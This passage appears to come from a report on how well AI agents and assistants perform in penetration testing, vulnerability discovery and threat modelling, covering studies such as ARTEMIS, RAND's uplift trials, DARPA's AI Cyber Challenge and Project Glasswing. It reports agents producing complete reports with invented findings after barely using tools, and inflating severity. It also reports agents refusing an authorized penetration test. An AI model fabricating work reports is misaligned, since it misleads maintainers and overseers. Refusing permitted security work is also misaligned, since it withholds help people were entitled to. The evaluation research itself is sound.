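ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once, with up to eight agents working in parallel, whereas one professional noticed a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS couldn't operate graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, while ARTEMIS reported some minor faults on a similar page and moved on. On an older server, the professionals gave up because their browsers wouldn't open its outdated login page, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and got in.

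When the researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore probably noticing vulnerabilities rather than exploiting them. This is a reason to doubt Deng and colleagues' view that PentestGPT v2's perfect record on easy and medium competition machines suggests it is ready for typical company systems. Every competition machine has a way in, so an agent never has to work out which of 8,000 machines to focus on.

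Lin and colleagues compare a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and scored higher than five of the ten professionals, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout or the university employee who monitored the network.

Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the study didn't test whether anyone could avoid detection. With ten professionals and one run of each version, Lin and colleagues had too little data for meaningful statistical tests. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

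Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while it was still surveying the network.

### Ten web tasks

Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz built ten websites with vulnerabilities modelled on real incidents. An experienced penetration tester solved all ten tasks first, to make sure they were fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine, according to Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*.

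Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success, including failed runs, and the other three cost between $1 and $10. On those three, the models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. At a 30% success rate, five independent runs would have an 83% chance of at least one success. This is good enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for a client who pays for a single test.

The tenth task required searching the public history of a company's code for passwords left there. The models attacked the website directly and never looked elsewhere. The human tester was quicker to recognise a dead end and try something completely different.

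The researchers also gave the models the whole domain that hosted the tasks, without saying where to look. The models then solved fewer tasks, at 2 to 2.5 times the cost per success, because they jumped between sites instead of following up the most promising leads.

In a separate test, an agent and a person investigated the same real break-in at a company. The agent worked for an hour, used its tools about 500 times and found nothing. The person took about five minutes to find the cause, an administration page that still had its default password. However, the person had the advantage of having watched the agent fail, and then searched with a much longer list of possible page addresses. The agent started with three locations from an earlier search and concentrated on those.

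### Early trials of assistance

In 2024, before AI agents could seriously compete with human testers, Meta studied whether its Llama 3 405B model helped people hack. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on one challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a similar challenge with Llama as an assistant.

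With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so any benefit could also have come from practice in the first. If the second hour ran into participants' scheduled meetings, time pressure could have worsened their results.

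A randomised trial avoids the problem of order because chance decides who gets the AI. Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned one from the research organisation RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half worked without AI. Both groups included novices and people with technical backgrounds.

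The participants attempted three complete attacks, which involved getting through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AI raised the share of novices who completed the easiest attack by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who did so by 5 points, but the estimates of how much AI helped participants complete attacks were generally not statistically significant.

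A statistically insignificant result in a trial of this size doesn't rule out a large benefit. If half of the participants were novices and all of those novices attempted the easiest attack, there would be about 39 novices with AI and 39 without. A 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, would then extend about 20 percentage points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of just under 20 points would be insignificant, but the true uplift for novices could be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 40 points.

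The harder attacks were even less informative. Almost nobody completed them, with or without AI, so completion rates could hardly differ between the groups. The result does show that the AI assistants available in 2025 were not enough for most people to complete these attacks.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give beginners enough basic skill or motivation to continue. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed one IT professional who was new to hacking competitions. It also suggests that AI helps beginners get an overview, but one person's experience can't show how much it helps.

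Refusals slowed people down too. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial tested the models with their safeguards on, as ordinary customers would use them. The results probably understate what someone could do with an unrestricted model.

### From chatbots to agents

RAND repeated the challenges with Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had eight hours and rarely completed the harder challenges.

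The models were newer than those in the earlier trial, and Claude Code could also run commands itself and act on the results. In the earlier trial, people used the models as chatbots, so a novice had to ask a useful question, follow the answer correctly and recognise when it had failed. With Claude Code, someone only had to give simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and step in when a program got stuck.

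The follow-up did not randomly assign novices to use Claude Code, so it provides no new estimate of uplift to compare with the 18 points. Because the instructions needed no expertise, Sperisen and colleagues infer that a novice could get the same results. This is a reasonable inference for anyone who can install the software, though they admit some people would find installation daunting. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using what another model had left behind on the target, so a fresh target might have taken longer.

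A university competition provides some evidence on how much difference it makes to use the same models as agents instead of chatbots. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 participants in a 24-hour event an assistant based on three Claude models. During the event, they also ran four autonomous agents with the same models on the same 17 new challenges. The best combination, a commercial agent with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. The run took about four hours and cost about $95.

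The people had access to the same models as the agents, but many gave the models too little information or repeatedly asked for the answer. The agents wrote their own prompts, ran their own commands and read the results. Tang and colleagues conclude that human prompting was often the bottleneck. The comparison favors the agents in some ways, because each had up to three attempts at every challenge and the second-place result is the best of 12 combinations. Results also depended on the model, with the four agents solving an average of 49% of the challenges with Sonnet 4.5 and 15% with the weaker Haiku 3.5.

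The change in RAND's results therefore probably came from both the newer models and the switch to agents. RAND's follow-up can't separate their effects because it didn't test the old models as agents or the new ones as chatbots.

### Teams that chose to use AI

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision in a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

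This sample is much larger than that of any of the trials, but the teams chose which group to join. A team that sets up an AI agent for a competition may be more experienced or more determined than one that registers out of curiosity, and might have solved more challenges even without AI. Adding more teams would reduce random error but would not remove this difference between the groups.

Reports on the competition seem to disagree about which teams gained most from AI. Help Net Security reports that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams.

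Weaker teams with AI solved many more challenges than weaker teams without it, while top teams with AI were mainly faster than top human-only teams. The figures for top teams come from very few teams. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it compared six AI teams with 48 human-only teams.

### Reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Penetration testers use it to look for vulnerabilities, and threat analysts use it to study malicious software. *Decompiling the synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with reverse engineering.

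The experiment had 48 participants, half of whom described themselves as experts and half as novices. Each person analysed one program with an AI assistant and another without it, so the researchers could compare each person's performance with and without the assistant. They measured performance by dividing a person's score for understanding the program by the time taken.

Novices using AI improved on this measure by about 98% and reached the level of experts, according to EURECOM, the French research institute where some of the team work. Experts showed no statistically significant improvement. They recognised standard algorithms two to three times faster but often spent the time saved on the unusual parts of the program.

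AI also led people to produce about 66% more notes, such as comments and descriptive names for parts of the code. Notes that people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but AI-written notes were not. This may be because working out what to call a piece of code is part of understanding it.

The most successful participants tended to ask AI for a summary when they first reached a piece of code, then did the naming themselves. Repeated questions about the same piece helped less and less.

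Some of the same researchers later tested nine models as autonomous agents on the same two programs. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compares the models with the ten people who had done best on each program. The table gives average scores out of seven, and average times for the people and for the three best models combined.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
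| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Average time, people | 75 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Average time, the three models | 10.5 minutes | 11 minutes |

For all three models, the researchers could statistically rule out an average score more than one point below the people's. None of the other six models met this standard on both programs. Each participant in the original experiment had AI help on one of the two programs, so the ten best on each probably include some who used it. This would make the comparison harder for the agents.

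The agents read widely through the code and seldom reread any of it, whereas people returned to the same parts several times. The agents' approach worked on two small programs, but a large one may not fit in a model's context window. Among 4,000 real programs, 2% to 39% were too large for a million-token window, depending on the type of program.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it from people who misuse it.

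### Experience, speed and false reports

The studies of assistance used different tasks, models and measures, so the sizes of their results aren't comparable. The direction is more consistent.

| Study | How people came to use AI | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 62 people | Everyone used it second | 22% more phases, not significant | 6% fewer phases, not significant |
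| Aguirre and colleagues, 157 people | By chance | 18 points more completions of the easiest attack | 5 points more |
| Basque and colleagues, 48 people | Everyone used it on one of two programs | About 98% more understanding per unit of time | No significant change |
| Hack The Box, 1,078 teams | By choice | 3.2 times the solve rate, all teams | 1.69 times, top 5% |

In every case, less experienced people seem to gain more in what they can complete or understand. Only the reverse-engineering experiment provides strong evidence of this. The two trials with insignificant results suggest the same pattern, but each is weak evidence on its own. The tasks may explain part of the pattern, since an expert who would solve an easy challenge anyway has little room to improve.

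Novices who gain from AI assistance don't necessarily match experts on harder work. In RAND's trial, few novices or experts completed the difficult attacks with the assistants of 2025. The agents of 2026 could complete them but did most of the work themselves, so a novice's own skill mattered much less.

Speed is harder to compare fairly. In RAND's trial, novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group look slower than it was. The same effect could explain why Hack The Box's AI teams were slightly slower on average, even though the best of them were several times faster than the best human-only teams.

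Most of these studies also leave out the time needed to check the results. In a capture-the-flag task, a hidden string confirms success, but in a penetration test someone has to investigate every reported vulnerability, and a false one can take as long as a real one. Irregular found that agents reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings when there was no hidden string.

People who use AI don't always do this checking. In the university competition, they typically ran a suggested command and returned its output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reading them. Before the event, most had said they preferred to understand a command before running it. In about 20% of sessions in the reverse-engineering experiment, people followed false leads from the AI, such as vulnerabilities that didn't exist, and spent up to twice as long on them. Experts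 were among those most affected.

Agents can also report work they didn't do. Doria and colleagues found 17 runs that scored zero. In 12 of these, all by open-weight models, the agents made almost no use of the tools but still produced complete reports with invented findings.

The false positives from ARTEMIS had passed its own triage module. The better version rated 10 of its 11 submissions as high or critical severity, including both invalid ones. The clinic's contractor would have to check nearly all of them urgently, because such ratings give almost no guidance on where to start.

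## Results on real software and reports from users

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains, unlike a practice target that researchers built, so the number that an AI system finds doesn't show how many it missed. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) partly solved this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting vulnerabilities in real programs. The competing systems also found some that nobody had planted.

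### The AI Cyber Challenge

The competition ran from 2023 to 2025, and seven of 42 teams reached the final. Their systems had about 143 hours to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities. They wrote most of them by hand, based on past mistakes, so that they would not be in the models' training data. Some tasks required searching a whole program, and others only a recent change to it. Eight of the changes contained no planted vulnerability and tested only whether a system could find a real one.

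The points reflected how much work each kind of submission would save a developer.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes it and leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A judgement on whether a scanner's report is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the submissions about one vulnerability | −7 to 7 |

Most submissions lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. Teams also lost 6% of their score on each task if only half of their submissions were right, and 13% if only 40% were. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share that were right, so a team could be wrong fairly often and still lose little of its score. The developers of a real project would probably be less forgiving, because they would have to investigate every false report.

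DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43. DARPA describes this as patching 68% of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 real vulnerabilities and produced patches for 11 of them, all 11 in Java programs.

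DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task was any successful submission, including a judgement on someone else's report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $6,600 for each planted vulnerability they found. It covers seven separate searches for the same vulnerabilities but excludes the engineers' salaries.

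The final scores are a poor guide to which system was best at finding vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability. Two strong systems stopped making progress, probably because one task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory, and its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability.

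The real findings needed more checking than the planted ones. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 candidates from the competition, more than DARPA's first count of 18. Some needed no further work because developers had already changed the code. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests programs with random inputs, had already found another. Other findings fell outside a project's threat model. For example, the developers of Apache POI, which reads Office documents, warn users to expect any type of error when opening a file, so they don't treat such errors as vulnerabilities.

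After the final, the teams kept searching real software under a bonus scheme that Cybersecurity Dive describes, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Woeste reports that one team's system, FuzzingBrain, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. The projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, confirmed 43 of these and patched 36.

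### XBOW and Big Sleep

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities and decides which reports are valid. XBOW, a start-up that sells AI penetration testing, entered its agents in many bug bounties. In June 2025, it ranked first in the United States on HackerOne, a website that hosts such programmes.

By its own count at the time, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 130 of the vulnerabilities and accepted another 303. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as "informative", which usually means that nothing needs fixing. Most of the rest were still waiting for a decision. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of how often a report led to a repair. XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the results reflect human review as well as the agent's work.

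Google provided a rare comparison between an AI agent, Big Sleep, and an older tool, a fuzzer. In 2024, Big Sleep found a vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google then ran a fuzzer on the same code for 150 processor-hours without finding the vulnerability. This suggests that Big Sleep can find vulnerabilities that fuzzing misses, although one case isn't enough to tell how often. In August 2025, Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found, mostly in open-source software.

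### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's project is much larger. In April 2026, the company gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for bugs. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In October, Anthropic merged the project with its scheme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

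In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Partners have kept most of the details private to protect their users, so outsiders can't check the total.

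Anthropic also used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which showed these figures on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The models flagged a candidate | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report after this review | 1,862 |
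| Maintainers received a report without independent review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 12% of the vulnerabilities. The share was 6% in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports.

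VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used Anthropic's ledger, a list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry has a code computed from the finding's details, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered them. Once a maintainer has received the report, the entry also shows the finding's status and severity ratings. The project's name and the type of bug appear only when the period for keeping the report private ends.

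KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard counts every finding for which maintainers have released a patch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already compared the dashboard's September figure of 421 with the ledger's 202. The dashboard's figure rose to 629 in November, so patching had not stalled, although the number of patches is small.

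VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. It takes this as evidence that the findings are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. At the 1.4% rate VulnCheck gives for vulnerabilities in general, attackers would have exploited about six. The difference could be due to chance, or maintainers may have fixed the vulnerabilities before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the project.

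In the commentary *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's experience is some evidence against his view. Before Mozilla tried Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). But the 271 found with Mythos Preview came from a separate search, which may have used more time and computing power. Settling the question would require testing several models on the same code with the same budget.

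### What the totals leave out

According to the dashboard, the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed (the true-positive rate). They had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones, so the rate for the other 83% could be higher or lower.

The firms also count a real finding as valid even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although a slow one.

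Many real findings are less serious than the model estimated. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. A maintainer who used the model's ratings to decide what to fix first would have treated more than a third of these findings as more urgent than they were.

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. VulnCheck puts this at 4.4% of all findings, but most candidates don't yet appear in the ledger. Duplicates make up about 23% of the 7,349 that do. They count against the claim that a model finds what nobody else can, but they don't show that its findings were wrong. In one case that VulnCheck cites, another company, AISLE, had found and fixed a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic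 reported it.

Some patches might also have been made without Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts any patch that arrives after a report, so the total would include fixes that maintainers were already working on.

Anthropic also doesn't report how much code its models searched. DARPA's finalists searched 54 million lines, but Anthropic counts projects, which range from small libraries to operating systems. By May, its models had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in just over 1,000 projects, or roughly 23 per project. Without knowing how much code the models read or how much computing power they used, readers can't tell whether this rate is high or compare the cost with that of a human review.

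Finally, neither total separates the vulnerabilities that an older tool would have found. All seven finalists in DARPA's competition used fuzzing alongside language models, and two relied mainly on fuzzing to find vulnerabilities, so their results don't measure what the models added. A fair comparison would give an ordinary fuzzer the same code and computing budget, as Google tried to do on a small scale with SQLite.

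### From report to installed patch

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model showed that an attacker could forge the certificates that identify a genuine website, so a fake bank website could look authentic to the bank's customers.

Before Anthropic reports a finding like this, it or one of the outside firms reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. Someone then writes a report for the maintainers, who have to confirm the vulnerability, fix it without breaking anything else and release a new version. The wolfSSL maintainers have done this, and the dashboard doesn't count any steps after the release.

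Users are safe only after they install the new version. If the clinic's heart monitors contained wolfSSL, their manufacturer would have to add the repaired library to its software and test it. The clinic would then have to update the monitors when no patient needed them. A single report can therefore create work for hundreds of manufacturers and a very large number of users.

The first backlog is in human review. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in early October that Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, the models had found almost 9,000 more, but people had reviewed only about 400 more.

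A second queue forms between review and reporting. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates that need no report. Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the others.

The third queue is of reported findings waiting for maintainers to patch them. Between early September and early November, maintainers patched about 26 of Anthropic's findings a week, while its models added nearly 1,500 candidates a week. At that pace, maintainers would have needed more than three years to patch the 4,458 reported findings that remained, even if Anthropic had stopped searching in November. It will probably take less time, since some of the reports are false and others describe problems that maintainers will decide not to fix.

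In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. The project was then less than seven weeks old, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs they knew about. An average that covers only finished repairs leaves out the slow ones, so a two-week average can coexist with a large backlog.

Companies can fix their own code faster. In three weeks, customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in software they controlled. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't have to report vulnerabilities to volunteers and wait for a reply.

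Waiting for a fix is more dangerous if attackers can find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different searchers are finding the same bugs more often as models improve. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high- or critical-severity vulnerability, and 45 days for others. It will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update. The deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers to fix the vulnerability, but if they can't do so in time, attackers will learn the details while users are still exposed.

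### Maintainers under pressure

Maintainers' accounts of AI-generated reports vary widely. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, complained in 2025 about worthless reports generated with language models. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers once received mostly "slop" but says they now get high-quality reports. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude flagged the issues in 25 projects in October 2026, and that some led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to control machines remotely.

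Stenberg's more recent experience has been mixed. KIberblick reports that in May, after hours of checking, only one of five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview proved to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. In November, Stenberg said that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 that VulnCheck followed, curl had rejected 19 (76% of those it had judged), rated six as low severity and not yet judged nine.

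That 76% doesn't contradict the dashboard's 94.2%. VulnCheck links the curl reports to OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October for projects that ask for scans. OSS Scanner sends findings to maintainers without human review, which shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to the maintainers. The 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms checked. Curl's developers may also apply a stricter standard than a hired reviewer, since they know which inputs an attacker could control.

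Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity problems only in public, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Private reports need careful handling by a few trusted people. Anyone can help with a public report, but attackers can read it too.

Smaller projects suggest that the number of reports matters as much as their accuracy. Maintainers had patched 58% of FuzzingBrain's 62 findings. KIberblick says its own AI-assisted scanner reported 120 findings in 15 projects and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It checks every finding and includes evidence that maintainers can reproduce. KIberblick promotes this scanner, so its figure needs some caution. Still, maintainers can plausibly deal with an average of eight well-documented reports per project more easily than with dozens of unchecked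 ones.

The number of vulnerabilities being fixed has still risen sharply. In November, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the previous month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update. The kernel's developers treat almost any bug that might affect security as a vulnerability, so the Linux figure includes many that would be useless to attackers.

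Horne credited AI with speeding up discovery and repair, but the figures don't show how many of these vulnerabilities AI found. A British government trial called Project DROMOS used advanced models to search live government networks and found hundreds of "potential" security issues, some of which may be false positives.

Many organisations were already slow to install the patches they had. The centre says even attackers linked to foreign states often get in through vulnerabilities that already have a patch. More patches will not help an organisation that can't install them, and each release gives attackers a clue about the flaw in the old version.

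### Surveys of users

Companies that sell security testing ran both of the detailed surveys of how people use AI in this work. One of them, the software vendor Pentest-Tools, surveyed 158 practitioners on 17 and 18 June 2026. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) reports that all of them already used AI-assisted tools, so the results do not measure how common AI use is. Only 18% were penetration testers or members of red teams. The largest groups were security engineers (23%) and IT managers (22%).

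They used AI most where a mistake does little damage.

| Task | Practitioners using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Scanning and discovery | 74.1% |
| Writing reports | 69% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities and combining them into attacks | 36.7% |
| Retesting after a repair | 34.8% |
| Work after gaining access to a machine | 25.3% |

Pentest-Tools' headline figure is that 88% of the 147 people who had used AI to generate findings encounter results that need significant manual checking. That total combines the 61% who said between 5% and 25% of their findings needed it with the 27% who said more than a quarter did. Someone with one such finding in 20 therefore counts towards the 88% just as much as someone with 10 in 20. One in 20 might even be an improvement on an ordinary scanner, depending on how common false positives were before.

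One respondent described a much worse case, in which a tool produced 300 findings and two days of triage showed that 250 were junk. When Pentest-Tools asked respondents for their biggest frustration, 51 of 156 named false positives or invented findings. The question invited complaints, but respondents could name any frustration, so it is informative that about a third chose this one.

The survey also asked whether a team could triage more than 500 AI-generated candidates from a single test. About 20% said they had a workflow for this, 39% said it would strain the team and 30% said it would be unmanageable. With 158 respondents, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points from sampling alone. The question was also hypothetical, and 500 candidates would be a lot for most single tests. Still, the answers fit the maintainers' experience that time to check findings is scarce.

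Respondents most often named business logic, meaning what an application is supposed to do, as something AI tools fail to understand. One gave the example of changing a number in a web address to see another person's data, which resembles the flaw in the clinic's booking form. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better than the tools these respondents used.

Intruder, another company that sells testing, surveyed 500 security and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain. *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 55% say their organisation already uses AI penetration testing across its environment. Another 36% have tried it without adopting it widely, and fewer than 1% have no plans to try it. Leaders may count different products as AI penetration testing, from an agent that carries out a whole attack to a scanner that uses a language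 model to write its reports.

Only about a quarter of the leaders Intruder surveyed named the quality of the testing as one of their biggest barriers to adoption. More chose data privacy (40%), safety on live systems (36%) and doubts about whether auditors and regulators would accept the reports (28%). This seems to conflict with the complaints about false positives in the Pentest-Tools survey, perhaps because that survey asked mostly people who work with the findings, while Intruder asked leaders what might stop them from buying. Intruder found a similar divide among its respondents. Only 5% of those who lead security within software development said nothing would damage their trust in AI testing, compared with 19% of chief technology officers.

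Security professionals who use AI testing tools don't necessarily trust them. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* that over three-quarters of respondents to another survey said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. Respondents could report only the misses they later discovered, and many probably didn't check whether a person or an older scanner would have missed the same flaws.

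The sponsors also benefit from particular answers. Intruder reports that only 4% of leaders think they test often enough, which is a reason to buy automated tests. Pentest-Tools, which sells validation tools, concludes that validation now matters most. This doesn't make either result wrong, but the companies chose the questions and which answers to headline. The figures on what people do, such as using AI more for reports than for exploits, are probably more reliable than those on what worries them.

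## Threat modelling and threat intelligence

Practitioners say that AI testing tools often misunderstand what an application is meant to do. This weakness also matters in threat modelling, which often takes place before the application exists. Language models can draft a threat model or summarise an attack report in minutes, and researchers have tested how much of their output is correct.

### From a diagram to countermeasures

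Threat modelling usually starts with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists the diagram's four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In the clinic's diagram, the patient is an external entity, the booking site is a process and the records server is a data store. Data flows link the patient to the site and the site to the server. A language model can draft the diagram from design documents, but it will probably leave out anything missing from them, such as the heart monitors that share the network.

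The clinic then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system with different levels of trust. One lies between the internet and the booking site, and another between the site and the records server. A model can suggest boundaries, but somebody has to check them against how the system is actually run, for example whether the hosting company's staff can log in.

To list the threats, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft named after the initials of its six categories.

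| Category | Meaning | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger logs in as a patient |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters an allergy record |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An employee reads a neighbour's file, and no log shows it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The booking form shows one patient another's appointments |
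| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of requests stops all bookings |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | A patient's account gets an administrator's powers |

In a common version of the method, all six categories apply to a process, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows. The clinic's five elements therefore give 2 + 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 17 combinations. A rule-based tool can produce a standard warning for each one. A language model can also use a description of the site's purpose, so it might list a more specific threat, such as one patient opening another's appointments.

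An attack tree shows how an attacker could carry out a threat. The goal is at the top, and each level below divides it into alternatives or required steps. Suppose an attacker wants to copy the clinic's records. One route is to exploit the booking site (five days' work) and use its connection to the server (one day). The other is to steal an employee's password (one day) and get onto the internal network (two days). The fastest attack takes min(5 + 1, 1 + 2) = 3 days. If the clinic adds a second login check that makes the password route ten days longer, the fastest attack takes min(6, 13) = 6 days. Further work on passwords would not lengthen the fastest attack until the clinic also repaired the booking site.

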